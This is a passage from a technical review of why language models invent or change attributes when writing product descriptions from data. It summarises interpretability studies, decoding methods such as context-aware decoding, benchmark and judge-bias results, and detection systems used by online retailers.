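A head counted as a retrieval head if its score, averaged over about 600 tests per model, was above 0.1. About 3–6% of the heads in each model qualified, and 45–73% never copied anything. A base model and its fine-tuned versions used largely the same heads, with correlations above 0.8 between their scores.

To test whether the heads cause the copying, Wu and colleagues masked them, removing their contribution. With the top 50 masked, every model scored below 50 points on the hidden-sentence test, while masking 50 random heads did much less damage. One hidden sentence recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco. With some retrieval heads masked, the model mentioned the sandwich but left out the park, and with all of them masked, it recommended the Golden Gate Bridge, as one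 would expect from its language-model prior.

The masking experiment shows that models need these heads to copy, but not that failures in these heads cause most ordinary errors. The evidence for that is correlational. When an unmasked model invented an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the prompt, which carries little information. In other cases the heads were active but focused on the wrong part of the text. The score counts only exact copies, so it misses heads that help turn "waterproof" into "keeps out the rain".

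*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) reports that a model's last attention layers can copy a name by themselves, but only if they attend to its context. In a product table, the label "brand" may therefore help the model copy "toryburch". *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) finds that making a model copy is easier than making it recall, and that interventions can direct it to individual words in the prompt. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) uses the retrieval score to choose which heads to optimise for long texts.

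Stronger copying is not always better, because a prompt may contain distracting facts. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) changes selected heads to reduce their influence. In its main experiments, searching for heads across several types of fact at once preserved correct completions better than searching within one type.

### When memory outweighs the source

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, studied what happens when a model has accurate source material and still gets it wrong. They examined Llama-2-7B-chat on question answering, data-to-text writing and news summaries, using answers in which annotators had marked the hallucinations. They calculated two scores:

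- **External context score.** For each attention head, this takes the 10% of source tokens with the most attention and averages their vectors. It then measures how similar the average is to the vector for the word the model is writing.
- **Parametric knowledge score.** This concerns the feed-forward layers, which alternate with the attention layers and store much of what the model learned in training. It measures how much such a layer changes the probabilities of the possible next words.

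If a late feed-forward layer shifted most of the probability from "silk" to "cotton", for example, its knowledge score would be high.

Of the model's 1,024 heads, 1,006 had higher context scores in truthful answers than in hallucinated ones. The heads with the largest differences tended to be copying heads. Hallucinated answers had higher knowledge scores in the later layers. These results are correlations, and the first partly follows from how the context score is defined, since an answer that sticks to the source will resemble it. The knowledge score is also imprecise because it counts any change in the probabilities, including one that favours the correct word.

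Sun and colleagues then replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random noise and, separately, multiplied the output of five knowledge-bearing layers by ten. Both changes made truthful answers less probable, and did so more than the same changes to neighbouring heads and layers. This is causal evidence that these heads and layers matter for truthful answers, although a tenfold increase is drastic and the researchers did not measure an error rate in this experiment.

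AARF (Add Attention Reduce FFN) is a gentler intervention that combines the two scores while the model writes. When the combined score passes a threshold, AARF strengthens the copying heads and weakens the knowledge-bearing layers. GPT-4o judged the resulting answers more truthful overall, but Sun and colleagues say only that they improved "to a certain extent".

Their most useful finding for developers is that a model can attend to the right passage and still give an unfaithful answer. In 77.5% of the hallucinated cases, according to GPT-4o, the heads had attended to the relevant part of the source. The model apparently lost the information on its way to the output. A developer therefore can't assume that a model attending strongly to "silk" will write it.

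Hu and colleagues found a similar gap using only the models' outputs. They asked models to choose between two similar scientists, using a description and one decisive fact. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight model configurations, and many errors occurred even though the model correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts.

The two scores can also be used to detect errors. For Llama-2-7B, the better version of the detector gave a hallucinated answer a higher risk score than a truthful one in about 75% of pairs, compared with 73% for the best competing detector and 50% for guessing. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the two detectors reached 82% and 81%. A shop could use such a detector to decide which descriptions to check first, but not to approve any unchecked.

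### Features for known and unknown names

A model also needs some way to recognise when it lacks a fact. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for one using sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that break a model's internal vector down into a few active features from a very large set, so researchers can see which inputs activate each feature.

In one study, researchers asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. One internal feature was active almost only for known entities, such as the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another almost only for unknown ones, such as the invented "Turquoise Submarine".

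Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller chat model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and even a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly. The model normally declined to answer a question about a made-up player called Wilson Brown, but it invented an answer when this feature was strengthened. The vectors added to strengthen the features were about twice as large as the model's own internal vector, and the effects were weaker in larger models, so the features probably explain only part of the behaviour.

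Claude 3.5 Haiku has a related mechanism, in which features for declining to answer are active by default and features for familiar names suppress them. The model can therefore invent an answer when a name is familiar but it has not learned the requested fact. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he did not write. A well-known brand such as "ZARA" could have the same effect on a model that writes product descriptions, even if the model has no information about the particular jeans.

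These experiments are about recalling facts rather than reading them from a source, so they are more relevant when a model invents an attribute the shop left out than when it changes "blue" to "black". *HalluSAE* (2026) is closer to the second problem because it identifies features associated with swapped numbers and names. That evidence is also correlational, so it doesn't show that suppressing those features would prevent the errors.

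### Confident decoding

Tian, Narayan and colleagues (2019), in *Sticking to the Facts*, turned the distinction between source and prior into a score for each word. Their confidence score combines two numbers:

C = A + (1 − A) × P_B

A measures how much the decoder relies on attention to the source, from 0 to 1. P_B is the probability of the word in a second language model that cannot see the source. A word gets a high score if it draws on the source or if it is routine enough to need no support. Some made-up values show how this works:

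| Word | A | P_B | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "silk", which is in the source | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| "is" | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| "cotton", which is not in the source | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| "zip", which is not in the source but is common | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The score exposes the cotton but largely misses the zip, because the second model treats a common feature much like a common phrase.

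Confident decoding changes training as well as decoding. The network learns mainly from reference words with high confidence scores, so it trains on fewer unsupported words. During generation, the system multiplies each word's probability by a power of its confidence score. Some versions also replace words below a threshold with a blank, which they delete at the end.

One biography table gave Frank Lino's birth date and birthplace and described his picture as an FBI surveillance photo. From this table, a pointer-generator model generated the description "an American criminal defense attorney". According to the human-written reference, he belonged to a crime family. With confident decoding, the model generated only "an American", which is faithful to the table but not very informative.

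Human raters judged 500 biographies from each system:

| System | Faithful | Fluent | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 79.6% | 93.6% | 19.1 |
| With confident decoding | 86.8% | 94.6% | 17.0 |
| Pretrained transformer encoder with LSTM decoder | 75.6% | 95.2% | 20.1 |
| Confident decoding, low threshold for blanks | 79.4% | 97.0% | 19.3 |
| Confident decoding, high threshold for blanks | 84.8% | 89.6% | 18.7 |

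The pointer-generator's seven-point gain is statistically significant, but its texts also became shorter and covered slightly less of the table. In the other design, the high threshold improved faithfulness but reduced fluency. The raters accepted a detail if either the table or the reference supported it, so a guess that happened to match the reference could count as faithful.

Most of the gain seems to come from the training. The PARENT precision score rose from 77.6 to 79.5 with the full method, but only to 78.3 with ordinary training and adjusted probabilities during generation. Adjusting only the probabilities did not reduce recall, so it is a reasonable option for a shop that needs to keep detail.

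### Context-aware decoding

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed a rule that needs no training. Context-aware decoding runs the same model with and without the source before choosing each word, and favours words that the source makes more likely. If a logit is a word's score before the softmax, the rule is:

new probabilities = softmax[(1 + α) × logit with source − α × logit without source]

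The weight α sets the strength of the correction, and 0 gives ordinary decoding. The same rule in terms of probabilities is:

new probability ∝ p(with source) × [p(with source) / p(without source)]^α

Suppose a model is about to name the material of a silk dress. With α set to 1, the calculation is:

| Word | With source | Without source | Reweighted value | Share between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
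| "silk" | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45² / 0.10 = 2.03 | 0.83 |
| "cotton" | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50² / 0.60 = 0.42 | 0.17 |

Ordinary decoding would choose "cotton", but the rule chooses "silk". With α at 0.5, the share for "silk" would be 0.68, so the rule would still choose it.

Shi and colleagues tested eight models, using a weight of 0.5 for news summaries. With LLaMA-30B, context-aware decoding raised an automatic factuality score from 76.8 to 87.8 on CNN/Daily Mail and from 47.7 to 66.4 on XSum. In one XSum example, the summary from ordinary decoding gave an actor's age at death as 82, which was not in the article. The summary from context-aware decoding left out the age and named two of his television series, both mentioned in the article.

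The rule helped even more when a passage contradicted what the model had learned, raising LLaMA-30B's accuracy on such questions from 9.6% to 37.7%. FLAN-T5, a model trained to follow instructions, gained much less because it already used its source well. The accuracy of its larger version rose from 73.0% to 77.1% on these questions but fell from 85.5% to 82.5% on ordinary passages.

### How favouring the source can cause errors

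The formula favours words that the source makes more likely, whether or not the source states them. For example, the keyword "jeans" makes "zip" more likely. If the source raises the probability of "zip" from 0.02 to 0.30, its reweighted value is 4.5, while a supported word that rises from 0.10 to 0.20 gets 0.4. The share of the two words' combined weight that goes to "zip" grows from 60% to 92%, so the rule could make guessable additions more common.

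The decoding rule can also penalise a correct word that the model expected anyway. Suppose the source lists blue jeans with white stitching. If "blue" has a probability of 0.60 both with and without the source, its value stays at 0.60. If "white" rises from 0.02 to 0.20, its value is 2.0, so the model writes "white jeans".

Lee, Park and Lim observed this kind of failure in *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026). A passage gave 1960 as a year in which the US hockey team won Olympic gold. Llama-3.1-8B answered "1960" with ordinary sampling, but with context-aware decoding it answered that the passage did not provide the year. Across six models, 7.1% of the answers that sampling got right on ordinary passages became wrong with context-aware decoding.

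Reweighting also risks favouring very unlikely words. A word with a probability of 0.004 with the source and 0.00001 without it gets a reweighted value of 1.6, almost as high as "silk" in the earlier example. This could produce odd wording in a long description. Shi and colleagues measured factuality and overlap with the references but did not ask people to rate fluency.

### Newer versions of the contrast

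Several refinements are meant to keep the benefit without damaging answers that were already correct. AdaCAD (2025) sets the strength of the correction according to how much the predictions with and without the source differ. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) is designed to prevent losses on cases that need no correction. DeCoRe (2025) contrasts the model with a copy of itself in which the retrieval heads are masked.

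Lee and colleagues instead changed what the second run removes. Context-aware decoding takes away the passage and also changes the instruction to use it. Their method, factorized contrastive decoding, separates the two. One extra run keeps the passage but tells the model to ignore it, and another keeps the instruction but substitutes an unrelated passage. If ℓ is the log-probability of a word under the full prompt, its new score is:

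score = ℓ + 1.0 × (ℓ − ℓ with opposite instruction) + 0.5 × (ℓ − ℓ with unrelated passage)

The instruction gets the larger weight because its effect is much smaller and occurs mainly when the passage contradicts the model's memory. Replacing the passage changed the log-probabilities about 22 times as much as reversing the instruction. These are the average scores out of 100 for the six models:

| Method | Passage contradicts memory | Ordinary passage |
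|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Context-aware decoding | 68.1 | 72.6 |
| AdaCAD | 63.4 | 74.8 |
| Factorized contrastive decoding | 67.4 | 75.5 |

Factorized contrastive decoding keeps most of the gain on contradictory passages and avoids the loss on ordinary ones. Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes the model choose likely words more often, had almost no effect, so the improvement comes from the contrast. In the same tests, *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* averaged 3.8 points less than factorized contrastive decoding, about the same as ordinary sampling.

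A stricter prompt is simpler than factorized contrastive decoding but helped less. Telling the models to follow the passage even when it contradicted their own knowledge raised their scores by 3.4 points on one set of contradictory passages and 1.2 on another. The decoding method added another 6.5 and 7.3 points. When the passage lacked the answer and the models had instructions to reply "unknown" in such cases, the method raised the share of "unknown" replies from 44.1% to 50.0%. The other half still gave an answer that the passage did not contain, which is the same kind of error as adding an unlisted zip.

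The method takes about three times as long as ordinary sampling and needs access to the probabilities of the possible next words, so it will not work with a service that returns only finished text. Lee and colleagues tested it on short answers, not whole descriptions. They warn that a system should check passages from sources it does not control, because the method makes a model follow false passages too. If a shop's database lists a silk dress as cotton, a rule that favours the source will make "cotton" more likely.

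## Tests of large language models given the product data

A shop that uses a language model through an online service usually cannot change how the model chooses its words, so it can only put the product specification in the prompt and ask for a description. The measured rate at which current models then invent facts depends on the model, the task and, to a surprising degree, who counts the errors.

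### Phone descriptions from specifications

QUINTD-1, a benchmark with five tasks and no reference texts, resembles a shop's situation. The model describes something from a short list of Wikidata facts, summarises an ice hockey game, writes a weather forecast, captions the data behind a chart, and describes a phone from its record on GSM Arena, a website of phone specifications. Each task has 100 test inputs. The average phone record is about 1,280 tokens long and includes network bands, colours and price.

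Kasner and Dušek introduced the benchmark in 2024. According to *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, they found at least one error in 76–86% of the texts by several open models with 7 billion parameters. The newer study repeated the test with GPT-4.1 and the Qwen3 models, using GPT-5.1 as the main judge. The judge marked each faulty passage and gave it one of four labels:

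- "Incorrect fact" is the label for a contradiction.
- "Not checkable" is the label for an unsupported statement.
- A misleading passage gives a wrong impression without being strictly false.
- "Other" covers bad grammar, repetition and irrelevant remarks.

Omissions don't count as errors, but claims that can't be checked against the data do. The judge's instructions include an example about a television actor whose data give only an occupation and a date of birth. In it, a wrong birth year is marked as an incorrect fact, and "popular" and "Indian" are marked as not checkable. By that standard, calling a phone "sleek" would also be an error.

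These are the average numbers of errors per phone description, with no training beyond the original model:

| Model | Incorrect facts | Not checkable | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.01 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.21 | 0.79 | 1.17 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.42 | 0.61 | 1.22 |

In 100 descriptions, GPT-4.1 contradicted the specification once but made 104 statements that the specification does not support. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, made 42 contradictions but fewer unsupported statements, 61. Some of the unsupported statements may be harmless advertising language, because the counts do not separate invented features from flattering adjectives. GPT-4.1 made fewer errors than Qwen3-32B on all four other tasks but not on phones.

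The number of additions depends heavily on the judge. The researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Pro check the Qwen3 texts. For Qwen3-32B's phone descriptions, the two judges found almost the same number of incorrect facts (0.03 and 0.04 per text), but GPT-5.1 found 0.42 uncheckable statements per text and Gemini found 0.03. As a result, 34% of the descriptions contained an error according to GPT-5.1 and only 10% according to Gemini. Only GPT-5.1 judged GPT-4.1's texts, so a more lenient judge might well have given a much lower figure than 57%.

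People have a similar difficulty. Three of the researchers marked errors in 240 texts from all five tasks. Their agreement on the average number of errors per system was 0.81 out of 1 for incorrect facts, but only 0.50 for uncheckable statements. On individual texts, agreement was moderate for both types (0.55 and 0.53).

### Fine-tuning and distillation

Small models are cheap to run, so it would be useful if training could make them more faithful. The researchers first fine-tuned the models on WebNLG, a set of about 40,000 pairs of Wikipedia-style facts and human-written texts. They then tried distillation, with a large model as the teacher and a small one as the student. For phones, the best results came from this procedure:

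1. The researchers take 100 real phone records, without descriptions.
2. A program makes partial copies of each record, keeping some blocks (such as the display and the battery) and dropping others. This gives 1,381 records.
3. In some of these copies, the program swaps blocks between phones, so that one phone may get another's battery.
4. The teacher, Qwen3-32B, writes a description of each record.
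5. The student, Qwen3-1.7B, trains on the records and descriptions by maximum likelihood.

The table compares versions of the small model with the teacher. Lengths are in tokens:

| Model | Incorrect facts | Not checkable | All errors | All errors (Gemini) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, prompt only | 0.42 | 0.61 | 1.22 | 1.34 | 122 |
| Fine-tuned on WebNLG | 0.90 | 0.31 | 2.16 | 2.67 | 776 |
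| Distilled, 100 real records | 0.38 | 0.49 | 1.03 | 0.92 | 193 |
| Distilled, partial records | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 189 |
| Distilled, partial records with swaps | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 181 |
| Teacher, prompt only | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 183 |

Fine-tuning on general pairs from WebNLG halved the number of unsupported statements but doubled the number of incorrect facts. It also made the texts more than six times as long, so the number of errors per 100 tokens fell from 1.0 to 0.28. The lengths varied widely, and just over half of the texts had errors of the "other" type, which includes repetition, so some descriptions probably ran on and repeated themselves. WebNLG's texts average only about 30 words, which may be poor preparation for describing a long phone record.

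Distillation worked better because the training records had the same form as the test records. The number of records was not the only factor, since a student trained on 500 real records instead of 100 made 0.72 errors per text, more than one trained on partial records from the original 100. The researchers suggest that shorter records are easier to learn from and that swapping blocks prevents overfitting. Swapping may also make the student rely on the record, because when a phone is listed with another phone's battery, the student cannot get the battery size right from memory.

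A version trained on a mixture of plain and swapped copies made 0.65 errors per text, compared with 0.47 for the other version, but the share of texts with an error was almost the same (38% and 39%). With 100 test phones, it is hard to say which version is better.

The best student is probably less faithful than its teacher, which is about 19 times its size. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, the two were equally faithful, but the student's texts had three times as many incorrect facts. With Gemini as the judge, the student's texts had four times as many errors. In the human check, the distilled model averaged 0.69 errors per phone description and the teacher 1.06. This comparison is unfair to the teacher because the researchers chose the inputs mainly by looking for errors in the large models' own texts, which raises the teacher's count.

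Both judges found that distilled models covered more of the important content than the same small model did with a prompt alone, so the student did not achieve its lower error rate by saying less. By contrast, when the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on restaurant descriptions instead of WebNLG, its errors on phones fell from 0.65 to 0.39 per text, but its coverage score also fell, from 3.23 to 2.43 out of 5.

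### Facts that contradict what the model knows

Altering the facts in a source shows whether a model relies on the source or on its memory. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* does this with facts about Czech and Slovak people, places and events. The researchers wrote each input as one to nine triples and prepared three kinds:

- The 1,023 factual inputs are true.
- The 912 counterfactual inputs replace names, dates and other values with real ones of the same type, so that the statements become false.
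- The 912 fictional inputs use invented names.

Nine open models, with 1.7 to 122 billion parameters, expressed each input in one or a few sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a minority language in Germany with about 25,000 speakers. Kimi K3, a large language model, scored the faithfulness of the resulting 102,492 texts from 1 to 5 and labelled their errors.

Kimi K3 flagged unsupported content in about 0.6% of the texts by the two largest models, which have around 120 billion parameters. For the three smallest models, the figure was between 3.6% and 12.8%, depending on whether the model itself had classified the input as factual, counterfactual or fictional. On matched inputs, the average faithfulness score was only 0.049 points lower for the counterfactual version than for the factual one, and 0.030 points lower for the fictional one.

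Older models could be much worse at this. Before Shi and colleagues applied context-aware decoding, LLaMA-30B followed a passage that contradicted its memory in fewer than 10% of cases. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a modern model with clear instructions will usually write "red jeans" if the source describes the jeans as red.

The models still occasionally relied on memorized facts instead of the input. One altered input dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, and Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the correct year. Another gave 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl, and the model rejected the date because Kryl had not yet been born. The prompt already included an instruction to preserve every value exactly. A longer prompt, which added a warning that some inputs would contradict common knowledge and an instruction not to correct anything,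 changed the average score by only −0.012.

The test may understate the problem for famous products because the researchers chose local facts that language models only partly know. Even the two largest models classified just 52–54% of the inputs correctly, compared with about 33% for guessing. A model that never learned the true fact has little to use in place of the input, whereas models may have read a popular phone's battery size thousands of times. But inputs that the large models classified as counterfactual scored only 0.02 points lower than those they classified as factual, so classifying a statement as false evidently did not stop these models from repeating it.

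### Bias in the judge

The researchers first used a different judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its scores for the same texts showed a penalty of 0.177 points for counterfactual inputs, more than three times the penalty under Kimi K3. It also flagged unsupported content in 3.2–10.7% of the large models' texts. Anyone relying on DeepSeek alone would have concluded that models have substantial trouble with facts that contradict their memory.

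Comparing the judges with people showed which one to trust. The researchers scored 540 texts by hand and adjusted the judge's instructions until DeepSeek's scores matched theirs better. They then scored another 108 texts as a fresh test. The measure of agreement is weighted kappa, which takes more off for large differences than for small ones:

| Judge | Texts used for tuning | New texts |
|---|---|---|
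| Claude Opus 5 | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.555 | 0.350 |

Claude Opus 5 agreed best with the human scores but was too expensive to use on more than 100,000 texts, so the researchers chose Kimi K3. DeepSeek's weakness would have been easy to miss, because it came within one point of the human score on 81% of the tuning texts.

DeepSeek's errors also varied with the type of input. When the researchers told it which inputs were factual, fictional or counterfactual, its average score for counterfactual texts rose by 0.25 points, while its scores for factual ones stayed flat. This suggests that it had been marking down some texts for repeating false statements, although its instructions said to treat every input as true. However, telling it the category lowered its overall agreement with the human scores.

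Kimi K3, the judge, scored factual texts 0.35 points higher than humans did, but counterfactual texts only 0.16 points higher. That difference of 0.19 is about four times the 0.049 penalty found in Kimi K3's scores, so even this small penalty may come from the judge's bias and not from the models that wrote the texts.

The same bias could affect a shop's own checks. If a judge has learned that most jeans have a zip, it may mark an unlisted zip as correct and an unusual fastening that the source does list as an error. Tests on ordinary products would not reveal this, so the shop would need human labels for products with unusual attributes to compare the judge's errors on those products with its errors on the rest.

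### Does a larger model invent less?

The title of one study seems to give a worrying answer. Mahapatra, Roy and Garain (2025), in *Factual Inconsistency in Data-to-Text Generation Scales Exponentially with LLM Size*, fine-tuned 19 older models with between 70 million and 13 billion parameters on five datasets. Despite the title, inconsistency generally falls as models get larger. It follows an exponential decay:

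inconsistency = C × e^(βx) + D

Here x is the model's size in billions of parameters, D is the level at which the curve flattens, and C is the curve's height above D at size zero. Inconsistency is 1 minus an automatic consistency score between 0 and 1. Where the fit was good, β was between −1.8 and −0.6. If β is −1, each extra billion parameters removes 63% of the remaining distance to D, so 5% of C remains at 3 billion parameters. Mahapatra and colleagues accordingly find little improvement beyond 3–4 billion parameters.

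The curve did not hold for restaurant and video-game descriptions when the models chose words by greedy or beam search instead of sampling. Inconsistency then rose with model size. The researchers suggest that these methods may reinforce errors in the training data, or that larger models overfit such narrow topics. Either would fit Mahapatra and Garain's earlier finding that performance drops more in larger models when references diverge from their source. The newer study used no human ratings and tested no models with prompting alone.

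Newer models partly match this curve. On the short triples in English, the average faithfulness score was 4.70 for small models, 4.94 for medium ones and 4.97 for large ones, which left little room for improvement at the largest sizes. On phone records, however, errors kept falling well beyond 4 billion parameters. Between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, they fell from 1.17 to 0.49 per text according to GPT-5.1, and from 0.69 to 0.10 according to Gemini. Models that can handle a few triples probably still have difficulty with a long specification.

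Increasing model size seems to reduce contradictions more than additions. For phones, GPT-5.1 counted 93% fewer incorrect facts from Qwen3-32B than from Qwen3-1.7B, but only 31% fewer uncheckable statements. GPT-4.1 had the fewest contradictions of the four models and the most additions. This matches the theory that contradictions and additions have different causes.

### Why short lists of facts give lower rates

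Length explains part of the gap between the 0.6% error rate on triples and the 57% rate on phone descriptions. One phone description printed in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* has eight sentences. If each sentence had an independent 0.6% chance of containing something unsupported, about 5% of such descriptions would have at least one addition. At 10.7%, DeepSeek's highest rate for large models, the share would be 60%, and length could explain nearly the whole gap. But Kimi K3 agreed much better with people as a judge than DeepSeek did, so length probably explains very little of it.

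Longer sources are also harder to express, but length had only a modest effect on scores for the triples. Kimi K3's average score across all nine models fell from 4.53 for a single triple to 4.36 for four to nine triples. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, scored about 4.95 regardless of the number of triples.

Both studies tested Qwen3-1.7B, so their results can be compared for the same model. The Wikidata task in QUINTD-1, like the test with triples, uses short lists of facts, with an average length of about 122 tokens. GPT-5.1 flagged uncheckable statements in 31% of the model's texts on the Wikidata task, and Gemini flagged them in 20%. In the test with triples, the rate for the smallest models was at most 12.8%. Source length cannot explain the difference, since both sources are short.

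The instructions are a likely reason for the difference. For the triples, the model is instructed to express every fact and not to "infer, assume, embellish, or generalize" beyond them, which leaves it few decisions to make. To describe a phone, it has to choose which of dozens of specifications matter to a buyer and connect them in readable prose. At either step, it can add a claim that the record does not support, such as that the battery lasts all day. Phones are also a familiar topic, so the model has many such claims to draw on.

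Models may respond to this freedom differently. GPT-4.1 made errors in 11% of its Wikidata texts and 57% of its phone descriptions, while Qwen3-32B made errors in 33% and 34%. A shop could try to make its task more like the triples task by asking for a few named attributes at a time and forbidding additions. The resulting text would probably be duller, and neither study tested this approach on product pages.

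### Persuasive listings and edited products

The problem is more acute in property listings because they have to persuade. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) presents AI Realtor, a system with three modules. One predicts which features of a home a listing can credibly promote, another matches them to the buyer's preferences, and the third uses retrieval to find features that stand out. Yang evaluates hallucination separately from readers' preferences, which makes sense because an invented sea view would make a listing more attractive.

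Editing an existing listing looks safer than writing a new one because most of the text is already there. In *Attribute-Aware Controlled Product Generation with LLMs for E-commerce*, researchers at Amazon used Claude Haiku to change or remove one attribute of a product and rewrite its title, features and description to match. They did this to create training data for programs that extract attributes. Their method relies on instructions in the prompt, whereas Chan and colleagues built entity labels into the network.

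Annotators with experience of online retail compared 2,000 edited products with the originals, with three people judging each. They rated 99.6% of the texts as natural and 96.5% as containing valid attribute values. More than 90% used the changed attribute consistently, so the title, features and description may disagree in up to one product in ten. These rates are far better than those for phone descriptions, but the test was easier because a value counted as valid if it suited the type of product, even if it was invented.

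In one published example, the model had to edit a listing for a Wi-Fi antenna, changing its gain (a measure of how strongly it focuses the signal) from 18 to 24 dBi. It did so throughout the text, but it also lengthened the cable from 15 to 20 feet, raised the power of the network adapter from 2,000 to 2,500 milliwatts and called the mounting brackets "robust". The researchers present this as a successful edit, and for artificial training data the extra changes may not matter. But a shop that updated a real listing this way would be selling a cable five feet shorter than advertised, and checking only the gain would not catch the mistake.

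## Reports from deployed systems

Several companies that publish generated product text have reported how much they produce, how they check it and, less often, which errors they found. These reports can show what kinds of errors reach shoppers and which checks are workable for millions of products. Because deployed systems also rely on cleaned training data, filters and human reviewers, the reports cannot isolate how much one conditioning method, such as copying, reduces invented attributes.

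### JD's copywriting system

In February 2021, JD began using a system that writes descriptions for its product recommendations. Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2021) report in *Automatic Product Copywriting for E-Commerce* that it had produced 2.53 million descriptions by September. One of the system's two generators is a transformer with a copy mechanism like the pointer-generator's. The other is a pretrained transformer, which JD uses mainly for new products and for categories with little training data.

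One description gave the iPhone 11 a pop-up camera, which some other phones of the time had. Zhang and colleagues call such cases rare but give no rate. They screen the descriptions in three steps:

1. A program checks each text against dictionaries of words and numbers for the product category. Its rules look for wrong combinations, so they can reject "pop-up camera" for an iPhone 11 and still allow it for other phones.
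2. Trained grammar checkers reject badly written texts.
3. People review what is left.

On average, 80% of a day's descriptions passed. Descriptions could also fail for reasons other than false attributes, and Zhang and colleagues don't break down the rejections, so the 20% rejection rate doesn't measure how often descriptions contained false attributes.

They give much more detail about sales. The click-through rate (clicks per product view) was 4.22% higher than a year earlier, and the conversion rate (purchases per click) was 3.61% higher. Other changes at JD during the year could explain part of this, but in a randomised test with more than five million visitors, the copying generator raised clicks by 3.44% and conversion by 3.40% compared with JD's previous generator.

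Neither rate measures faithfulness, since a description that invents a pop-up camera may also help sell a phone. Before the launch, ten people ranked the generators' texts for fluency, relevance and variety, but not for whether the source supported them. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Enhanced Product Descriptions in eCommerce* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a generator trained on Walmart's descriptions. Its abstract similarly lists search ranking, clicks and unspecified human assessments as measures.

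Amazon's *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (Liu, Haque and colleagues, 2025) reports that reviewers accepted 97.21% of 150,000 texts from a system that writes search adverts. Claiming too much accounted for 13.92% of the rejections, or about 0.4% of all texts. Adverts are easier to keep accurate than product descriptions because a 30-character headline leaves little room for invention.

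When Liu and colleagues rechecked a sample of the reviewers' decisions, they found that 3% of the acceptances were wrong. If that rate holds for the whole set, the reviewers accepted unsuitable adverts amounting to 2.9% of all texts, slightly more than the 2.79% they rejected.

### A cheap check followed by a language model

Human review is too expensive for a marketplace with billions of products. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), also at Amazon, describe a cheaper detector for listings that a language model has completed or rewritten in *Hallucination Detection in LLM-enriched Product Listings*. The detector works in two phases and compares the new text only with the original listing.

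The first phase aims for high recall, meaning that it flags a large share of the invented attributes. In the simplest version, a program searches the original listing for the generated words. It passes the brand "Lilly Pulitzer" if the product's name includes those words, but flags a size of 12 by 10 inches that isn't in the listing. Other versions also accept similar spellings or words with similar vectors, so that a paraphrase can pass.

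The second phase is designed for high precision, the share of flags that are correct. Claude 2, a language model from Anthropic, receives only the flagged values and checks whether the listing supports them. This saves money because most values are never sent to the model.

Jiang and colleagues tested the detector on 2,765 short values, such as colours, and 12,126 passages of free text. They report the results only as multiples of Amazon's targets, which they don't disclose. F1 combines precision and recall in one score. These are the results for exact word matching, followed by Claude 2 with a simple prompt:

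| Measure | Short values | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, first phase | 1.05 × target | 0.23 × target |
| Recall, first phase | 1.09 × target | 1.11 × target |
| F1, first phase | 1.07 × target | 0.36 × target |
| F1, both phases | 1.08 × target | 0.37 × target |
| Share sent to Claude 2 | 7.4% | 12.5% |

The detector exceeded its targets on short values but raised far too many false alarms on free text. A target cannot be higher than 100%, so at most 23% of the first phase's flags on free text were correct. Claude 2, which was meant to remove the false alarms, hardly improved the score.

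Common-sense inferences caused some false alarms. In one case, the generated listing recommended a pair of sandals for walking. The original listing didn't mention walking, so the first phase flagged the value, and Claude 2 failed to clear it. The annotators had accepted the value because people obviously walk in sandals, so the flag counted as a false alarm. Free text leaves more room for such inferences than colour does, and annotators have to use their own judgement more often.

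The detector correctly flagged "walking" for the sandals under a strict definition of faithfulness, which the annotators applied more leniently. Its low precision therefore comes partly from disagreement about what counts as an invention. A shop would have to decide this before using such a detector, since someone who accepts "walking" for sandals might also accept a zip for jeans.

*When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026) found a similar trade-off when checking 500 Amazon listings for wrong brands. A simple rule flagged every listing whose title didn't contain the manufacturer's name. It caught all the wrong brands, but only 56% of its flags were correct. A language model caught 84%, and 83% of its flags were correct. The model could match brands to manufacturers, but it tended to accept unfamiliar publishers as plausible. Using the model to check only the listings flagged by the rule would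 still miss 16% of the wrong brands.

These precision figures would be much lower in most catalogues, because about half of the test listings had a wrong brand. If only 5% of listings had a wrong brand and the methods' error rates stayed the same, about 7% of the rule's flags and 21% of the language model's would be correct.

### Checks on whole catalogues

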